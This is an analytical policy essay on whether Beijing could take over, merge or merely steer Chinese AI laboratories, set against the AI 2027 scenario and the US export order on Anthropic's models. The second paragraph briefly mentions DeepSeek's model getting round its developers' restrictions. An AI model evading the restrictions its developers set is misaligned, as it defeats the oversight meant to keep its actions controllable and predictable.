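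If the party's control over AI developers varies over time, when to negotiate matters more than which ministry to negotiate with, and late 2026 may be a good time. On 30 September Zeng Yi, who directs a safety institute under Beijing's city government, argued in a newspaper aimed at party officials that nobody should deploy superintelligent AI until scientists have confirmed that humans can control it. Zeng was also one of the Future of Life Institute's seven reviewers, so his article is better evidence that such arguments can reach party officials than that the leadership accepts them. A negotiator who expects official interest in AI safety to fade should ask for measures that are hard to undo, such as monitoring equipment in data centres, and rely less on a general promise of restraint.

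The evidence so far supports dealing with the government on prohibitions and with the companies on how their models behave. Beijing has shown that it can block a sale or a shipment, which no company could guarantee with a pledge. But DeepSeek's engineers know what their model did when it got round their restrictions, and the official handling an incident channel might not understand the explanation without them. The two governments could let technical staff from the laboratories join the calls, although Chinese engineers may need permission to attend a meeting abroad under Beijing's current travel rules.

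## Whether the state could or would take over the laboratories

If the party-state took over the laboratories, a foreign negotiator would no longer have to choose between ministries and companies. No leading private developer had become state property by early December 2026. But nationalisation is only the last of several steps, and officials could get much of what they want from it through the earlier ones.

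### Five steps

| Step | Observable sign | Seen by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Minority stakes | A state fund appears on the shareholder list | Yes, at DeepSeek and Moonshot |
| Directed allocation of chips and staff | Officials decide which laboratory gets scarce chips, or move researchers between employers | Partly. Officials ration Nvidia's H200, but nobody has reported an order moving staff |
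| Compulsory sharing between firms | An order to give a rival unpublished methods or weights | No |
| A merged national project | Rival teams build one model under one leadership | No |
| Full state ownership | A state body holds all the shares and appoints the managers | Not at any leading private developer |

The state can take a stake in a laboratory as an alternative to taking it over. In The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?*, Angela Huyue Zhang argues that the National AI fund invested in DeepSeek to align its products with the rest of China's AI supply chain, especially Chinese chips. But DeepSeek was already adapting its models to Huawei's chips before the fund invested, so the stake may have changed little.

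The allocation of Huawei's next training chip is harder to classify. Huawei plans to give DeepSeek most of the supply of its Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027, and Huawei engineers have worked at DeepSeek's offices for an extended period, according to Freedom Bunker's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei's AI Chips* (2026), which summarises a report by The Information. This would be a clear example of directed allocation if officials had ordered it. No such order is publicly known, and Huawei has a good commercial reason to favour a customer whose engineers improve its chip.

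Chinese developers also share a great deal voluntarily. In September DeepSeek published software that can help its rivals run their models on Huawei's chips. As long as laboratories keep publishing, an order to share would mainly give others access to what they hold back, such as training data, failed experiments and unreleased models. If export licences made them stop publishing, officials would have more reason to compel sharing at home.

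In October the government set up a state-owned National Data Group to pool data across regions and industries, according to The News International's *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy*. That could give every developer better training material, but it doesn't require them to open their files to competitors.

### The takeover in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional forecast, describes a takeover that begins in mid-2026. In it, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, and its best company, "DeepCent", is about six months behind the American leader. China's leader distrusts software companies, but he starts to nationalise AI research after hawks in the party warn him about the race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

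"AI 2027" describes a scenario in which the companies at first share only ideas. By the end of 2026 they share model weights and divide tasks among their data centres, and over about a year the best researchers join a single collective led by DeepCent. The state builds a guarded site for them at the Tianwan nuclear power plant and sends it more than 80 percent of the country's new AI chips.

In the scenario AI 2027, China centralizes its AI research mainly because its laboratories have too few chips to keep up without government help. The leading American company is using its own models to make research progress 50 percent faster, so a rival with weaker models falls further behind. Gathering everything in one place also makes it easier to protect, and American cyberattacks on the site do little damage.

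Officials could concentrate chips at one site by sending new ones there, without confiscating any. If the country's stock doubles and 80 percent of the new chips go to one site, that site ends up with 40 percent of the total.

In theory, pooling the laboratories' chips would also bring the first result sooner. If five laboratories each had 20,000 chips and a new design that needed 100,000 chips for 50 days, each would take 250 days to test its design alone. Together they could test all five designs, one after another, in the same 250 days, with the first result after 50. If each design has an independent 30 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. But if the head of the merged project approves only two, the chance falls to 51 percent. The case for a merger therefore depends on whether its managers would keep funding designs they disliked.

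Chinese officials became alarmed about American models in 2026, as the scenario "AI 2027" predicted. They responded by proposing export licences, and state investors put money into DeepSeek while leaving its founder in charge. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe much of the scenario as guesswork. They got the date of a state takeover wrong, but that doesn't refute their reasoning, because Chinese developers are still short of chips.

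The scenario's reception in China is a poor guide to official thinking. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* found that many Chinese accounts left out DeepCent and the race with America, or toned them down.

### The case for steering

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay from mid-2026, argues that Beijing is more likely to steer the laboratories than to seize them. Officials already have many ways to influence a company, so they have less need to own it. The laboratories also depend on elite engineers, open research, commercial customers and the freedom to experiment. If the state took one over, its best people might leave and its work might slow, even with privileged access to state computing.

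The essay finds signs that Beijing knows this. Chinese policy documents stress better pay for researchers, movement between companies and institutes, and support for private firms. A 2025 law also reaffirmed private firms' place in the economy. Officials can build computing centres, set standards and bring companies into national projects without changing who owns them. The essay also finds no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved in the military industry, so the armed forces may not yet depend on a private company enough to want control of it.

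This is a strong argument that a takeover would have serious drawbacks. It is weaker evidence that leaders would reject one, because policies written in calm years don't show what they would do in an emergency. The Cairo Review predicts that even in a crisis, Beijing would begin with compulsory government access, controlled allocation of computing power and partnerships with state companies. Those measures resemble the early stages in *AI 2027*. The two accounts disagree mostly about whether Beijing would then merge the laboratories.

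Beijing might also handle a takeover badly. War on the Rocks describes officials struggling to impose order on 5,100 AI firms. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 percent, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days, badly hurting smaller companies. Two years later DeepSeek permanently cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75 percent. These price cuts show how hard it is to manage a whole market, but a takeover might involve only half a dozen laboratories.

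*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) describes much stronger central direction, with AGI a top priority for the party's technology planners. The science ministry and Beijing's city government backed an institute for general AI founded in 2020. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes another state-backed effort, in which Huawei and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences are testing AI that learns by interacting with its surroundings. These projects would give the state somewhere to gather researchers after a takeover, and they also let it pursue AGI without taking over DeepSeek.

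### How officials could do it

China's constitution lets the state expropriate private property in the public interest, with compensation. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets it requisition civilian resources once the country has mobilised. Compensation could be an obstacle, because DeepSeek at its October valuation would cost about ten times the National AI fund's starting capital.

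The state could gain control of DeepSeek far more cheaply by pressuring its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to hand over the votes he controls, because officials could then run the company without buying anyone out. Party discipline formally binds only party members, but Jack Ma's treatment and the travel approvals for executives' families show that officials have other ways to pressure a founder. Alibaba would be harder to take over quietly because it is publicly listed.

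To take over the laboratories, officials would also need their computers. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which makes it fairly easy to find. Big Chinese companies are increasingly buying banned Nvidia B300 chips directly rather than through intermediaries, according to a Chinese report summarised in ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026). If so, officials could find the best chips by asking only a few companies. China's current five-year plan also calls for national monitoring and dispatch of computing power, which would show officials what each centre has and let them redirect some of it.

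Beijing cannot take over chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, but the American licence rule of November 2026 will push some of the work done on them back to China. Tencent and Alibaba executives have told investors that Chinese laboratories will increasingly have to rely on domestic chips, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. The rule may slow Chinese developers, but it also increases the share of their computing that Beijing could take over.

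Outsiders would probably notice a merger. Barnett points out that few researchers can advance the most capable models, so a government would struggle to recruit them secretly. If well-known engineers at several companies stopped publishing within a few weeks of each other, that would be an early sign.

### What it would cost

Travel controls can keep researchers in the country, but an engineer who dislikes the new management can still change fields or do only what the job requires. Managers couldn't easily tell whether the engineer had run out of ideas or was withholding them.

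A takeover would also endanger sales abroad. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* reports that text services earn little inside China and that a growing share of Chinese laboratories' revenue comes from other countries. Some foreign governments already distrust these laboratories. Freedom Bunker reports that in October the US Department of Homeland Security published an order telling civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and outside services built on them. Commercial users could still buy them, but state ownership would give Washington a reason to restrict those purchases too.

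After a takeover, the state would also have to replace most private investment in the sector. Moonshot raised more than $3.9 billion between January and May 2026, according to Cheng. Together with DeepSeek's two rounds, that is more than three times the National AI fund's starting capital, though other state funds could contribute.

The Diplomat's *Is China Waking Up to the Dangers of AI?* (2024) suggests how badly investors might react to a takeover. It reports that after regulation expanded around the time of the move against Jack Ma, the number of new Chinese start-ups fell from more than 51,000 in 2018 to a projected 260 in 2024. Money raised by venture funds in yuan fell from $125 billion in 2017 to $5.38 billion. The article attributes both declines to regulation, but fundraising peaked three years before the crackdown. The fall of more than 99 percent in new companies is also so extreme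 that missing records may explain some of it.

### The record in chipmaking

China's AI chips are a partial success for state-led technology. Nvidia once supplied nearly all the AI chips in China's data centres. In the first half of 2026 its share was about a third, with Huawei close behind, according to figures from the research firm IDC quoted by Wilson (2026), in *Socialist Planning Beat the Tech Blockade*. Wilson's article is openly partisan, but its figures come from market researchers and the financial press. (Jensen Huang had put Nvidia's share at zero, so he and IDC were probably counting different things.)

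The share of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips that came out of the factory working also rose, from about one in five in 2024 to nearly two in five by February 2025. The industry standard is about three in five, so each working chip still took about one and a half times as much silicon as it would at that standard. Huawei also gained customers because the US and Chinese governments both restricted Nvidia's sales, so its market share overstates what planning achieved.

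The failure is in the wider semiconductor industry. In 2024 China was less than halfway to its 2025 target for making its own chips, and it still can't build the machines needed for the most advanced ones. A team in Shenzhen built a prototype machine in early 2025, but it hasn't produced a working chip. The government wants one by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

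The closest precedent for a merged AI project is Aishengna, a state-owned company set up in Shanghai in 2023 that combined engineers from several makers of chip equipment. By July 2026 its engineers had begun building Chinese versions of older Dutch machines. They knew what a successful machine looked like because their customers already owned one. Merged AI laboratories could similarly try to match American models while they were behind, but to overtake those models they would have to choose between ideas that nobody had tested.

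China's private laboratories may not overtake their US rivals either. In January Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company doing so within three to five years at "below 20 percent", Liu reports in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*.

### The American order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown that night.

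When the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). US officials exempted some trusted partners on 26 June. They lifted the controls four days later, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

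So neither speed nor secrecy is specific to China. Washington didn't publish the order or its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out, and the NDRC gave no reasons for reversing the sale of Manus. The American legal argument was also shaky. Mayer Brown notes that the department treated online access to a model as an export, contrary to three of its own published opinions.

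The American and Chinese orders differed most clearly in what people could do to contest them. By the end of June, a customer had sued to overturn the American order, and Anthropic had publicly called the security flaws minor. Meta and Manus carried out the NDRC's order, and neither is known to have challenged it in court.

Unlike the Commerce Department, the Chinese Communist Party has organisations inside companies and can pressure founders personally, so it could go from blocking a product to choosing a manager without a new law. The letter to Anthropic gave Washington no say over the company's research or management.

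In one respect, American laboratories are nevertheless closer to the security services than Chinese ones are. The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency. The Trump administration has also reportedly discussed buying stakes in AI companies. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay about the United States, predicts that government control will grow in stages, because the industry is too large and too closely tied to private money for a new Manhattan Project. That obstacle is smaller in China, where the leading laboratories are fewer and have less money behind them.

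### How likely, how fast and what might start it

If control is tight, officials could take over a laboratory within days by pressuring its founder. They would seldom need to, because they have little reason to accept the drawbacks of a takeover when companies already obey. A takeover would become likely only if a developer resisted on something vital, or became so important that leaders no longer wanted to rely on its obedience.

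On the divided-state view, a takeover is unlikely and would be slow. Xi could order a merger, but ministries would still compete to run it, and Hangzhou, Beijing and Shanghai would each want to host it. Companies could also hold back their best engineers. The year that *AI 2027* allows for the process would then be optimistic.

If the state's control tightens and loosens over time, the chance of a takeover is low in most years but could rise suddenly when leaders become alarmed. A takeover might also outlast the alarm that caused it, because a company can't easily rebuild a team after its researchers have moved elsewhere.

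Several events might prompt a takeover, but some would more likely lead to other measures. After a serious accident, officials would want to restrict a model, which they could do without merging the laboratories. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines one such outcome, in which a powerful Chinese model stays inside laboratories and ministries and the public hears only rumours. The Cairo Review lists the use of foreign computing as a possible trigger, but Beijing has tolerated that for years. A war over Taiwan would probably bring the fastest takeover, since mobilisation would give officials both the legal power and the motive.

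Short of war, the most plausible trigger for a state takeover is an American breakthrough in self-improving AI at a time when Chinese laboratories are badly short of chips. Pooling chips would directly address the shortage, but would do little about an accident or a disobedient founder. The shortage may get worse in February 2027, when the American licence rule starts to apply to existing data centres abroad. If Beijing then ordered Huawei to send most of its new chips to one laboratory and told rival companies to send their researchers there, the takeover would have begun, even if every company kept its owners.
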